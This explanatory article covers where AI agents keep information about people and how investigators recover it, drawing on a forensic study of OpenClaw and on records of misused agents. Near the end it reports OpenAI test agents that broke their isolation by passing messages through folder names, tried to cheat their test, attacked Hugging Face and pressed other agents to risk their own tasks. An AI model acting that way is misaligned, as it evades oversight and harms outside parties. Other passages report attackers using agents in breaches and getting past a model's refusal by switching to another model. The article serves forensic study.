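# Where a Seized AI System Keeps What It Knows About People: Weights, Context or External Memory

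## Which parts of an AI agent can hold information about a person?

A language-model agent is software that uses a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, to pursue a task over many steps. It can send messages, search files, make payments and keep notes. An agent that works with people collects information about them, which can be in the model's weights (the numbers that training sets), its context (the text the model receives for one step of work) or external memory (files and databases outside the model). Anyone who has to recover a name from an agent needs to know where to look, because these places differ in how long they last and in whether a person can open and read them.

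In a hypothetical case, investigators seize an AI agent that has spent months secretly recruiting people, giving them tasks and paying them. They also seize whatever machines and accounts they can reach. They want the people's names, a way to contact each of them, and a history of what each one did. There appears to be no documented case of investigators seizing an AI recruiter, but AI agents can already hire people. Help Net Security's *The AI criminal mastermind is already hiring on gig platforms* (2026) describes RentAHuman, a platform where agents can post paid jobs for human strangers, such as photographing a location or delivering an item. The article also covers a paper by Joshua Krook of the University of Antwerp, who imagines an agent splitting a terrorist attack into errands. One contractor buys fertiliser, another buys a backpack, and others rent storage, scout a venue and buy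 tickets. Each errand is legal, and no contractor sees the whole plan. The agent's own records might be the only thing that links the five people.

The nearest real case is Luna, an agent that operates openly and lawfully and that nobody has seized. Andon Labs, a safety startup, leased a shop in San Francisco and gave Luna $100,000, a corporate card and instructions to make a profit. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, Luna advertised the jobs, interviewed applicants by phone and managed the staff for months, though Andon Labs formally employs them. The case shows that an agent can already hire people and deal with them over a long period.

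### The model, the harness and the loop

An AI agent consists of a model and a harness, or "Agent = Model + Harness" in Modular's vendor documentation page *agent harnesses*. People often treat the model and the agent as one thing, a habit Raschka criticises in *Components of A Coding Agent*. The model takes a sequence of tokens (a token is usually a word or part of a word) and computes which tokens are likely to come next. Software picks one, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again, until the output is complete. A model cannot open a file or send a message on its own. The harness, which is the ordinary software around the model, does this by running the tools, and it also builds the context and saves the records.

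Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, explains how the two work together in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. An agent that deals with people can run on the same loop. Say that a courier writes to it that a parcel locker is full:

1. The harness assembles the context: standing instructions, a list of available tools, any notes on this courier, recent messages and the new one.
2. It sends that text to the model.
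3. The model's output is either a finished reply or a request for a tool, for instance a search of the notes for another locker.
4. If the output is a tool request, the harness runs the search, adds the result to the end of the context and sends everything to the model again.
5. The cycle repeats until the output is a reply. The harness delivers the reply to the courier and saves whatever its designers have told it to save.

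Step 4 matters most for where information sits. Codex resends the whole conversation with each request because its engineers chose to keep every request stateless, so the server doesn't have to hold the conversation between requests. Each context repeats the previous one exactly and adds new text. Bolin points out that a single turn can involve hundreds of tool calls. The text may then outgrow the context window, the maximum number of tokens the model can take in at once. Codex handles this through compaction, which replaces the older text with a shorter stand-in.

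In Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, the loop takes the form of two equations. Without their terms for goals and rewards, they are:

aₜ = π(xₜ, R(Mₜ, xₜ); θ)

Mₜ₊₁ = U(Mₜ, xₜ, aₜ, oₜ)

Here xₜ is the message that arrives at step t, aₜ is the action the agent takes, and oₜ is the result that comes back from the world. Mₜ is the memory at that step, which R reads and U updates. The model is π, with weights θ. The memory changes from step to step, while θ has no time index because the weights stay fixed, so whatever the agent learns from talking to the courier goes into M.

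### Six places, and who can read them

M is an abstraction, and a working system may store the information in several physical places at once. The table also includes the weights for comparison.

| Place | What writes it, and when | How long it lasts | Can a person read it directly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Training, before the agent starts work | Until someone retrains the model or deletes the files | No |
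| Context | The harness, for each call to the model | One call, unless something saves the text | Yes, apart from any encrypted parts |
| Activations: temporary values inside the model | The model, while it processes a context | Until the computation has used them | No |
| KV cache: stored activations | The same computation | Usually until the server needs the space or the session ends | No |
| External memory: files, databases, search indexes | The harness, often because the model's output requests it | Until someone, or the agent, deletes or overwrites it | Mostly |
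| Transcript: the saved record of a session | The harness, as events happen | As long as the operator keeps it | Mostly |

*Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) sorts agents' memory into token-level, parametric and latent forms, or roughly text, weights and the model's internal numerical states. For an investigator, the most important distinction is between text and the other two forms.

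Weights can hold information about people. A model can recite the career of a well-known politician because training on many pages about her has adjusted its weights. The weights file contains no entry under her name, only numbers that jointly shape every output. *Learning to Remember* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares the kinds of memory by how well an operator can govern them. It rates memory inside the model as the weakest for auditing and deletion, and external stores as the strongest for tracing an item's origin and logging its removal.

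Activations are the lists of numbers that each layer of the model computes for each token. The model needs some of these lists, called keys and values, for every later token, so the server stores them in the KV cache instead of recomputing them. Zhoubian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Memory for Large Language Models*, class the KV cache as short-term memory. It preserves fine detail about each token, but the size of the window, the space available, the rules for evicting old entries and the end of the session all limit it. An operator can extend those limits. *KEEP* (2026) presents a memory system for planning in embodied agents, such as robots, that stores KV caches in a computer's ordinary memory and loads the relevant pieces when the model needs them. Even then, the cache is computed from the weights and the text, so investigators who have the text learn nothing more about the courier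 from the cache.

Du lists plain text, structured databases and vector indexes as formats for external memory. A vector index represents each note as a list of numbers, so that software can search for notes with similar meanings. Most of this is readable, but it may differ from what people actually said. According to Du, a well-designed update step summarises, merges duplicates, resolves contradictions and sometimes deletes. In Du's example, a user corrects an agent's date format on 5 January, 12 January and 1 February. The agent may reduce these events to a single line about the user's preferred format, losing the three dates. That loss would matter more to an investigator who wants a history of someone's dealings with an agent than to one who only wants a phone number.

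A transcript comes closer to a full history. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a hosted service in which the session is an append-only log, to which the software adds entries without rewriting old ones. The log is stored outside the context window, so text can leave the context and remain on record. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* adds that the log covers every model call, tool call and result, and that an operator can reconstruct a whole run from it. Other harnesses may save much less. Anthropic's engineers note that messages removed from the context by compaction can be recovered only if they were stored.

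A harness also stores some data in encrypted form. Codex receives the model's reasoning as a short readable summary with an encrypted block attached, and OpenAI's newer compaction method also returns an encrypted item. Bolin writes that for customers who have opted out of data retention, OpenAI keeps the decryption key but not the data. Reading those blocks would therefore require both the operator's files and OpenAI's cooperation.

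### Why months of conversation leave the weights unchanged

During training, software compares the model's predictions with real text, works out how each weight contributed to the error, and changes the weights slightly to reduce it. It repeats this an enormous number of times. When an agent is at work, the model uses its weights to compute output from the context, and nothing in that computation changes them.

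A model can therefore discuss the courier accurately and at length, yet retain nothing once the context is gone. If the harness includes the courier's profile in the next context, the model can use those details again. Otherwise, it has only what it learned about the courier in training, which is probably nothing for a private individual. It may still produce a fluent answer that no stored information supports, which researchers call confabulation.

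The agent's continuity comes from its session log, as Anthropic's account of crashes illustrates. When a harness fails, the service starts a new one, which fetches the log and resumes from the last event, so nothing in the failed harness has to survive. The same weights with an empty log would start from nothing. On an ordinary set-up, the weight files would be identical on the first and last days of the operation, and investigators with both copies could confirm this by comparing checksums, which are short codes computed from a file's contents. But investigators may not have any copy of the weights, because an agent such as Codex sends its requests over a network to a model that can run on the provider's servers. In that case, the seized computer holds the harness and its records but no weights.

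Zhoubian and colleagues list exceptions, including the research designs Titans and In-Place TTT, which update some parameters while the model is in use. Operators can also train a model further on their own records, but this is a deliberate step outside the loop that conversation alone does not trigger.

### Having a record, finding it, and working out a name

"The agent knows who she is" can mean several things, and they call for different kinds of search.

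Saying that an agent knows something about a person can mean that a database, file or log contains a record, such as a line with the person's name and number. That record remains when the model is switched off.

Holding information can also mean being able to find the record when it is needed, and events at Andon Market showed that this is separate from having the record stored. Luna had written an attendance policy months before one worker arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. It issued warnings and arranged training, but it had lost track of the policy and recommended letting the worker go only after Andon Labs told it to search its memory for the rules. Luna also lost the staff rota the day after the shop opened and emailed every employee to ask for someone to come in.

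Du explains that such failures can occur because the message in front of an agent often makes a poor search query. A user who asks "Why did that crash?" needs a log from two sessions ago, which may share little wording with the question. A search for "Who worked for you in March?" could fail in the same way if the notes list people by nickname and errand. The agent might then answer that nobody did, even though the database lists them. An investigator who opens the database directly can read every entry without relying on the agent's search.

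Finally, the phrase can mean that the agent could infer who the courier is. Its notes might never name her but mention the district where she lives, her night shifts at a hospital and her brother's bakery. A model with those notes in its context, some general knowledge in its weights and a web search tool might identify her. Her name would then appear in an answer although no part of the agent had stored it. This answer is a hypothesis that needs checking against another source, since two people may fit the clues. A detective or a different model could make the same inference from the same notes.

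### An agent with 40 contacts

Whether the text of such an operation would fit in a context window, or could be trained into weights, depends on its length. For example, an agent might deal with 40 people for 26 weeks (182 days), exchanging 5 messages a day with each of them, counting both directions, at 100 tokens a message. It might also keep a 500-token profile of each person, with a name or alias, contact details, tasks, payments and a few remarks on character.

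Each person accounts for 910 messages, or 91,000 tokens, so all 40 account for 36,400 messages, or 3.64 million tokens. The profiles total only 20,000 tokens, the same as one day's messages and about 0.5 per cent of the whole correspondence. An investigator who recovered only the profiles would have every name and contact detail the agent had written down, but very little of the history.

These totals count each message once and exclude tool results and recorded reasoning. The files on a real machine could be far larger, because a harness that resends the conversation at every step and logs each request in full stores many copies of the same message.

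## Where do agents in use today keep what they learn about people?

Agents in use today keep most of what they learn about people as text outside the model, in files and databases that ordinary software can open. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), by researchers at Berkeley, Stanford, IBM and other institutions, draws on 20 in-depth case studies and a survey of 86 people who work on deployed agents. It found that 70 per cent rely on prompting an off-the-shelf model (giving it written instructions) instead of tuning its weights. That figure describes how developers adapt models, not where agents keep facts about people, but an agent with fixed weights has to keep those facts somewhere else. *From Storage to Experience* (Luo, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines agent memory as an external repository, separate from the frozen knowledge in the weights.

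Text is easier to update and check than a model's weights. If a courier changes her phone number, software can replace one line in a file with very little computation, whereas a model's parameters "cannot be rapidly updated", according to Hu and colleagues. *MAPLE* (2026) gives the example of a user called Sarah, whose agent has a note that she prefers code examples to prose. Sarah can correct or delete the note, and a developer who wonders why the agent answered as it did can look up what it retrieved. An adapter, a small set of extra weights trained on top of an unchanged model, could produce the same behaviour, but nobody could find the preference by reading those weights.

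Text also moves easily between sessions and products. OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that people run on their own machines. According to its *Memory overview*, it can import notes from the agents Codex, Claude Code and Hermes. External memory also improves results on long jobs. Du cites MemoryArena, a benchmark of linked tasks spread over several sessions, on which agents with an active memory completed over 80 per cent of the tasks, compared with about 45 per cent for agents with only a long context.

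### How a remark becomes a note and returns to the context

Suppose one of the 40 people in the hypothetical case is a courier called Agnes Holub. On 12 March she tells the agent on Telegram that the locker on Mill Street is full and that she can no longer work on Tuesdays.

The agent first has to extract whatever may matter later. A common method is to give the model the conversation and tell it to pick out lasting facts. The model might record "Agnes Holub: no Tuesdays since 12 March" but leave out that the locker is full, because somebody will soon empty it. Du separates agents by what controls this choice. Some follow fixed rules, such as writing a summary after a set number of messages. Others let the model request a save through a tool, and a few use models trained to manage their own memory. OpenClaw combines a fixed trigger with the model's judgement. Shortly before compaction, the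 harness runs an extra turn, invisible to the user, that prompts the model to save important facts.

The harness then writes the note to a file or database, and may add to or overwrite an older entry. OpenClaw's developers advise replacing an outdated preference in the user profile and keeping the dated history in daily notes. An investigator who read only the profile would see the current preference and no sign that it had changed.

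Next, indexing software makes the note searchable. For a vector index, it cuts the files into short passages and stores each one with a list of numbers called an embedding. Many systems also index the exact words.

Three weeks later the agent has to arrange a delivery for a Tuesday. The model outputs a search query for couriers' availability, and the search software ranks the stored passages by how well they match. The search can miss relevant passages. *Memorix* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested memory systems on programming tasks that drew on a shared history. On the first search, MemOS got 79 per cent of the shared material to every task that needed it, OpenViking 63 per cent and Mem0 58 per cent. Zhang and colleagues were presenting a rival system, and programming differs from managing couriers, but Luna's lost attendance policy was the same kind of failure.

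Finally, the harness pastes the retrieved passages into the context, and the model processes them like any other text. If the passages include the line about Tuesdays, the agent will probably choose someone other than Agnes.

### What a name looks like in each kind of store

Du describes a mixture of stores as the norm in production, so a single agent may hold Agnes's name in several forms.

| Store | What Agnes's entry might look like | How to find every mention of her |
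|---|---|---|
| Plain text file | "Agnes Holub, courier, Mill Street locker. No Tuesdays since 12 March." | Search the files for her name and any nicknames |
| Vector index | The same sentence, beside a long list of numbers such as 0.018, −0.044, 0.007 | Search the stored sentences, since nobody can read the numbers |
| Structured database | In a table of contacts: 17, Agnes Holub, courier. In a table of payments: 17, 12 March, $40 | Look up her number among the contacts, then search the other tables for 17 |

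Plain files are the easiest to read, but an agent may call the same person "Agnes" in one note, "AH" in another and "the Mill Street courier" in a third. A vector index may bring these notes together because it compares meanings. It can return the passages most similar to a question, but Du points out that it loses the relationships between records, such as what caused what. Exact strings such as account numbers need keyword matching, so OpenClaw combines it with the vector index. Stanford CS145's *Case Study* describes the same combination in QMD, a search engine that Shopify's chief executive, Tobi Lütke, built for his coding agent. QMD also uses a language model to re-rank the results.

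A database takes more work to set up because someone has to design the tables in advance, but it can then precisely answer questions such as who received more than $500 in April. For investigators who want a list of names, the best thing to find would be a contacts table with one row per person.

### How Gruber and Hilgert examined OpenClaw

In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) studied what OpenClaw, a personal AI assistant, leaves on a disk. To their knowledge, nobody had published a forensic analysis of such an assistant before. They read the source code to see where the program might store data, then installed version 2026.2.2-3 on a virtual computer running Debian Linux. They copied the entire disk before the installation and again after each action, such as sending a text or voice message, adding a calendar event or starting a subagent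 (a helper that handles part of a task).

Software compared each copy with the previous one and listed every file that had appeared, disappeared, or changed in name, contents or timestamp. Gruber and Hilgert filtered out changes the operating system makes by itself, then opened the remaining files and checked them against what they had typed in to work out which file recorded which action. They published the result as a catalogue, with a tool that extracts the files and merges them into a timeline, for investigators who have only a final disk image.

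Almost everything specific to the agent was in one hidden folder, named .openclaw, in the user's home directory.

### Following one contact through the files

If Agnes had dealt with an agent on that version of OpenClaw, the user profile, USER.md, would be a poor place to look for her because it holds details about the person the assistant works for, such as their time zone, projects and preferences. Current versions can also record that person's relationships in the file, so Agnes might appear there.

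The line about Tuesdays is more likely to be in the daily notes. OpenClaw keeps one file per date, so the line could be in the file for 12 March. Gruber and Hilgert found that the agent adds to these files when a user asks it to remember something, and that it is instructed to read the two most recent ones at the start of a session. A few days later, Agnes's note would no longer load automatically, but it would still be on the disk.

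A curated file, MEMORY.md, holds long-term facts, possibly including some about Agnes, and the harness inserts it into the model's standing instructions. In current versions, a background process called dreaming scores recent notes and promotes some of them to this file, but it excludes material that OpenClaw classes as untrusted. If that class covers messages from outside contacts, an agent could deal with Agnes for months without promoting anything she wrote. The search index, a single-file database in the common SQLite format, stores passages from the memory files with their embeddings, so it would repeat what the notes contain.

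Investigators would learn far more from the session transcripts, which Gruber and Hilgert call the richest source in the system. Each transcript is a text file with one event per line: messages in both directions, tool calls with their arguments and results, and whatever reasoning the model's provider released. If the agent paid Agnes through a tool, the transcript would show the request and the outcome. Each incoming Telegram message also has a header with the sender's display name, handle, numeric account ID, and the date and time. In the example from the previous section, the agent exchanged 910 messages with each person. If Agnes wrote half of hers, her account ID would occur 455 times in the transcripts, even if the agent had never made a note about her.

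All 40 people's messages might be in one transcript. According to it-huset's *Session Management*, a third-party guide, OpenClaw puts all direct messages into a single conversation by default, but other settings give each sender a separate one. The headers would let investigators sort the messages by sender. If Agnes also used WhatsApp, investigators would have to match her two accounts, unless the operator had already linked them. The documentation of openskynet, a separately maintained copy of OpenClaw, describes a setting that links one person's accounts across channels.

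Other files could add details. A folder for incoming media would hold any photographs or voice notes Agnes had sent, and the transcript would link each to its message. The session index can record the channel and the last recipient's ID. A settings file for Telegram controls who may contact the agent. The list of scheduled jobs might include a weekly message to her.

"Agnes Holub" may not be her legal name, because Telegram users can choose any display name. The account ID is a more reliable identifier, but linking it to a person could require records from Telegram or from whoever handled her payments.

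### Deleted sessions and newer versions

Deleting a session in the version of OpenClaw that Gruber and Hilgert tested removed the session from the index but left the text of its transcript in place. OpenClaw only renamed the transcript, adding the word "deleted" and the time of deletion.

Runtime logs, which record events inside the program, were much easier to lose. When OpenClaw started, it deleted log files older than 24 hours, so investigators who restarted a seized agent to question it could destroy evidence. They would also lose a way to detect tampering, because a tool call that appears in the logs but not in the transcript suggests that someone has altered the transcript.

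OpenClaw has since stopped storing transcripts as separate text files, according to Help Net Security's *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite*. OpenClaw now keeps an agent's sessions, transcripts and memory indexes in one database. OpenClaw's *Session state on disk* describes the transcript as append-only, and the harness uses it to rebuild the context for later turns.

Explicitly deleting a session in OpenClaw now saves a compressed copy of the transcript before removing the session's rows from the live tables, according to OpenClaw's *Store maintenance and retention*. These copies have no age limit by default, but each agent has a default disk budget of 10 gigabytes, and OpenClaw deletes the oldest archives first when it runs out. The transcripts of an operation with 40 people would be unlikely to reach that limit as plain text. A machine that has been through the upgrade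 may also contain the old transcript files in a migration archive, which does not expire automatically.

### Do other agents leave similar records?

Several widely used agents keep what they learn about people in files and databases. Kramer (2026), in *Blacklight*, found that Codex, Claude Code, Cursor and Antigravity CLI leave saved sessions, prompt histories, account details and settings on a user's computer. Kramer, who works for the security company SpecterOps, rates sessions as the most useful files to collect after login credentials. According to Nous Research's *Sessions*, the company's agent Hermes stores complete conversations from Telegram, WhatsApp and other platforms in one database, with the platform and a user ID for each session. *FALC* (2026), a proposed framework for AI forensics, also places a model's memory in databases and storage files, although it relies partly on Gruber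 and Hilgert.

AutoGen, Microsoft's framework for teams of agents, is an exception. An earlier study by Walker and colleagues, which Gruber and Hilgert compared with their own results, found that AutoGen had no persistent memory and no user profiles. It kept conversations only in the computer's working memory, which loses its contents when the power goes off. An operator who wanted to leave few records could choose or build a harness like this.

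To organise such comparisons, Gruber and Hilgert sort an agent's traces into five "planes":

- Reasoning and cognition: the reasoning text that accompanies the model's answers.
- Identity and configuration: the agent's settings, persona, permissions and credentials.
- Knowledge and recall: user profiles, notes and search indexes that build up as the agent works.
- Communication and input/output: messages, attachments and the accounts at either end.
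- Actions and effects: tool calls, scheduled jobs and their results.

The taxonomy is mainly a checklist, and one file can fall under several planes. Agnes's name might come from knowledge and recall, her account ID from communication, and her history of errands and payments from actions. The five planes covered everything Walker and colleagues had reported about AutoGen, and the findings of another study on the ChatGPT mobile app. Gruber and Hilgert regard this as a preliminary test because they compared published lists and did not examine those systems themselves.

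### What the files cannot settle

OpenClaw does not save the exact context that the harness assembled for each call. If the agent sent Agnes on an errand, investigators might find her note on the disk but could not be sure that the model had received it at the time. They could reconstruct some of the context, because the transcript records the text whenever the agent reads or edits a memory file, but it does not record changes that a person makes directly to those files. Zhang and colleagues describe the same gap in current memory systems generally, which store the sources but not which parts of them reached the model. Hermes narrows this gap by saving a snapshot of the standing instructions with each session.

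Reasoning traces are incomplete too. OpenClaw can save only what the model's provider sends. For models such as Claude and Gemini, as for Codex, that is a summary and encrypted data. Gruber and Hilgert found the summaries from Gemini 2.5 Flash informative, but they also cite research in which models' stated reasoning often omitted cues that had shaped their answers. A summary could therefore give reasons why the agent picked Agnes for a job but omit the real one.

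The same input can also leave different traces. When Gruber and Hilgert asked OpenClaw for a reminder, it sometimes created a scheduled job and sometimes edited a file of recurring tasks, so an empty list of scheduled jobs is weak evidence that the agent had nothing planned. Settings, credential files and the folder layout stayed the same from run toran, while reasoning, the choice of tools and the agent's own notes varied. Message headers are therefore a better source of names than the agent's notes, because ordinary code writes the headers, while the existence of a note about Agnes depends on the model's output.

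The study covered one agent on one operating system. Gruber and Hilgert did not examine working memory or network traffic, and did not test how long the traces survive.

### Records on one machine, weights on another

None of the files in Agnes's trail contains the model. Like Codex, OpenClaw can use a model that another company runs. Gruber and Hilgert used Gemini 2.5 Flash, which runs on Google's servers. Willison (2026) quotes an OpenClaw agent that was using Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic hosts. In that setup, the seized machine could hold every name, message and payment record, while the weights stayed with a provider that also uses them to serve other customers.

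The seized files would still identify the provider, because OpenClaw's settings record which company and model the agent used, and another file holds the access keys. Investigators could ask that company whether it had kept any of the requests. Some of the text may also have gone to OpenAI, whose service OpenClaw uses by default to compute the embeddings for its search index.

OpenClaw's *Session management deep dive* explains that in remote mode the agent's database is on a remote host, so the laptop someone uses to talk to the agent may hold few of its records. Investigators who seized only the laptop would need to find that host before anyone wiped it.

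Some operators run the model on their own hardware, with programs such as Ollama, LM Studio and llama.cpp. *Forensic Implications of Localized AI* (2026) examined all three on Windows and Linux by comparing disk images. It also captured the computer's working memory during conversations, because that memory may contain prompts the software never writes to disk. A machine seized from such an operator would contain the model's weights. These would usually be a published file that anyone can download, with nothing about Agnes in it unless someone had deliberately trained the model on her details.

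## What has been found when agents' records were recovered?

Investigators who recovered the records of misused AI agents in 2026 identified victims, reconstructed attacks and, in one case, worked out which city the attacker probably lived in. They read transcripts, notes and messages, without relying on any model's weights or activations.

### A stolen copy of Claude Code

The attacker in that case had taken over someone else's server and was using it to break into companies. The server's owner noticed, downloaded the attacker's working directory before cleaning the machine, and passed it to OALABS, a group of security researchers. According to OALABS's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*, the directory contained working copies of Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, with more than 1,000 saved sessions between them. The harnesses had saved the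 attacker's prompts, the tools the agents used, the models' reasoning and the ten times a model flagged a policy violation. There was so much text that OALABS had Claude write a program to help sort it. The sessions and other files in the directory documented breaches of at least 14 companies, but did not confirm that the attacker had made money from the stolen data.

The attacker identified himself by accident. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* reports that he asked Claude to help edit his résumé, which gave his full name, location, education and LinkedIn profile. The harness saved the résumé along with everything else in the session. Later, while checking whether someone had broken into one of his own machines, he confirmed his home IP address to the agent. OALABS combined these details with other evidence and concluded that he was probably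 a young man in Addis Ababa.

OALABS did not need the models' weights, which it could not examine anyway because Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex run on their developers' servers.

The same files could have led a careless investigator to the wrong person. The Claude installation had belonged to a software developer who used it to design websites. The attacker broke into the developer's server on 2 February 2026 and copied the whole installation to another machine on 16 February. The copy included the developer's old sessions, so innocent and criminal projects were mixed together. OALABS told them apart by putting the sessions in date order. The attacker had also kept other stolen Claude installations in compressed archives. A list of every name in those files might therefore include people connected to the attacker only as victims of his thefts.

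### What survived in Cisco Talos's collection

Talos, the threat-intelligence group of the networking company Cisco, has collected many such files from machines running Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), the hackers had accidentally exposed the files online. Different records survived in each case, and they revealed different things about the person behind the agent.

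| Operator | What survived | Clues to who the operator was |
|---|---|---|
| Credential thief | Instructions written for the AI, settings, tools and output, but no conversation | Speaks French and uses voice input |
| Fraudster | Saved memories and instructions for a scam chatbot | Probably speaks Russian; a username in file paths |
| Cryptocurrency miner | Server files and conversations | Speaks Turkish, and may live in Türkiye |
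| Bulk-mail sender | Five sessions and the project they produced | A web domain with a registered owner |
| Operator of an OpenClaw agent called Alex | Persona and memory files, conversations, reports and the agent's diary | Speaks Spanish |

In the credential thief's case, Cisco Talos had to work mainly from the instruction file. It described the operation in detail, including the services the tools attacked and how many keys they had collected. The names of the output files pointed to 54 targets. The instruction file revealed little about the thief beyond a language, whereas OALABS had obtained a name and a city from a full set of transcripts.

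The opposite gap appeared in the case of someone building tools to flood websites with traffic. The conversation survived, but some text files it referred to did not, and their contents remain unknown. A similar loss could hamper the search for a recruiter's contacts. If the transcript contains an instruction to message everyone in a file of couriers, and the file is gone, investigators know only that a list existed, unless the agent opened the file during a recorded session.

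Alex resembles the hypothetical recruiter more closely than the other agents do, because its operator had given it a lasting identity, a memory and standing instructions. After its first model refused to look for weaknesses in an app on Telegram, the operator switched to one without such safeguards. The agent then copied an app's database, which held records of over 1,300 users and several hundred cryptocurrency wallets. Its diary also described actions against victims, such as renaming one target's bot. Because a model wrote the diary, its account of events needs checking. Cisco Talos was able to compare it with the agent's reports and several Android apps from the same operation.

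The bulk-mail sender's records about people were also in a database. The system sent a message to each address, recorded whether it arrived, and could log when the recipient opened it and from which IP address. The project was built to handle tens of millions of records, far more than any context window could hold. But Cisco Talos went outside the recovered files to learn about the sender. The domain's registration named the company that people had connected with the site in 2009–2011, when the site was harvesting users' address books.

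Even a detailed record can leave an important question open. The bulk-mail sessions confirmed that the AI had drafted a political-themed advertising campaign, but not that anyone sent it. The cryptocurrency miner's server held many AI conversations, but none directly connected the AI with the mining software. In another case, 64 sessions were not enough to establish whether a Portuguese-speaking operator was a paid security tester or an intruder, because some of the evidence supported each possibility.

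Investigators may also need the records of more than one agent. The operators of Hephaestus, an attack toolkit, divided each operation among more than a dozen specialised agents so that none had the full objective. One agent's transcript would contain only part of the plan. If a recruiter worked this way, the agent that wrote to Agnes might never have received the other 39 names.

### The Aur0ra server

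The ransomware group Aur0ra, also spelled Aurora, encrypts organisations' files and demands payment to restore them. CloudSEK, a security company, examined an exposed server belonging to one of the group's affiliates. NetNewsLedger's *Exposed Aurora ransomware server reveals AI-assisted attacks, stolen credentials and crypto laundering* (2026) reports that the server held months of typed commands, stolen passwords, victims' data and planning sessions with Cursor, a programming assistant. From these records, CloudSEK's researchers counted more than 20 organisations in nine countries compromised between April and July 2026. Most had never appeared on the public leak sites where ransomware groups name their victims. The researchers worked with TRM Labs, a cryptocurrency-tracing company, to follow the ransom payments.

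The planning sessions were in Russian. CloudSEK found unusually long exchanges about one victim, including a complete plan for exploiting a Windows service. The plan is evidence of what the operator meant to do, but whether it worked has to be checked separately. Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actors Abuse Cursor Agent AI to Assist Ransomware Operations* summarises a Gambit Security study in which most of the agent's commands did not achieve their aim on the first attempt. Some succeeded after revision, and others produced only a report of the failed attempts.

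Gambit found that the group used Cursor with Claude Sonnet against ten victims between 8 April and 26 May. OODA Loop cites a Reuters count of at least seven companies confirmed as breached, and gives 21 May as the end date. The Gambit and CloudSEK investigations both used exposed infrastructure and cover overlapping weeks. The two companies may have analysed records from the same server, which would make this a single recovery.

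The records also contained the exact identifier of the Claude model, so investigators with legal powers could have approached its provider for more.

### How 1,200 agents at OpenAI shared information

The largest recovery of 2026 came from agents that had communicated with one another without permission. In July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a program through a specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data as proof. The agents were supposed to work in isolation. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs cannot be broken into in the intended way, and many agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat.

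Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that some agents discovered they could create folders in Artifactory, an internal store from which they could download software. Other agents could see these folders, so they used the folder names as messages. One agent posted a request for help on the evening of 8 July, and within six hours 76 agents had posted nearly 2,000 messages. By the end of 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents had posted over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to look for clues about how the test was scored.

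About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI calls HPIM, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents with identical weights had different information, depending on what had entered their contexts. When one agent found working Hugging Face passwords on the internet, it posted them on the board, which gave the other agents access to them without any training.

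One agent also used the board to pass its work to another. The first agent, which called itself PHASEONE10841, met a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget. It packed its notes into an encoded file and posted the file in pieces. The newcomer read the notes and decided it could skip a check that PHASEONE10841 had already made.

Stored messages lasted longer than the agents' working state. The agents ran in containers, which are isolated computing environments. Resetting a container returned an agent's memory to an earlier point but left its messages on the board. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all the main coordinators of the attack. Wijk and colleagues could not establish why. The coordinators' messages were still on the board when OpenAI copied it eight days later.

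Agents were already exchanging messages on an earlier board in Artifactory in June. On 6 July, after an outage and a security investigation, OpenAI replaced that copy of Artifactory with a new one, erasing the earlier messages. Wijk and colleagues saw only one transcript from before that date.

### Investigating without the main model

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000.

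The investigators could not question HPIM because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident. OpenAI stated that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators had a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the models' unedited reasoning. The copy had 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files, which came to about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files once reassembled. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so one agent's transcript could be longer than all the messages between the hypothetical recruiter and its 40 contacts.

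Wijk and colleagues used these records to work out who had directed whom. The newcomer that inherited the notes became a coordinator and sent roughly 10 per cent of all assignments while it was active. Of 30 agents chosen at random, nine had received work from it, directly or through other agents. It also appointed recruiters, which looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to risk their own tasks in experiments that would help the group. An investigator could trace assignments among people in the same way if the messages survived.

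The investigators thought "PHASEONE" was a stage of some joint project until their third visit, when they learned that it was an agent's name. Someone reading a recruiter's notes might make the same mistake with a courier's nickname.

To check how complete the transcripts were, Wijk and colleagues took 100 random messages from the board and searched for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. They concluded that the transcripts came from agents responsible for well over 95 per cent of the board's activity. Many had gaps, however, so together the transcripts covered only a little over 90 per cent of it. Agents had also exchanged a small amount of information elsewhere, including through files on outside services.

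In the hypothetical case, losing a random tenth of the messages would hardly matter for Agnes, who wrote 455 of them, but someone who wrote only once would have a one-in-ten chance of disappearing from the records. Real losses may come in blocks, as they do when a container resets or a transcript ends early, and a block could contain everything written by a person who worked for the agent for only a day.

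HPIM might have been useful for questions the investigation did not cover, such as how the behaviour had arisen in training or whether the agents would have done something worse in different circumstances. A record of one week cannot settle what a model would do in another situation, but running the model in that situation might. The investigators did not need such a test to find out which agent had posted the Hugging Face passwords.

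The three investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records because there was far too much text for them to read themselves. It produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, with mistakes that sometimes went unnoticed for a while. In one case it overlooked a large amount of data, and in another it confabulated differences between two sets of transcripts. Because it could give false answers even with the records available, the investigators tried to check important findings against the original text, but they could not check everything.

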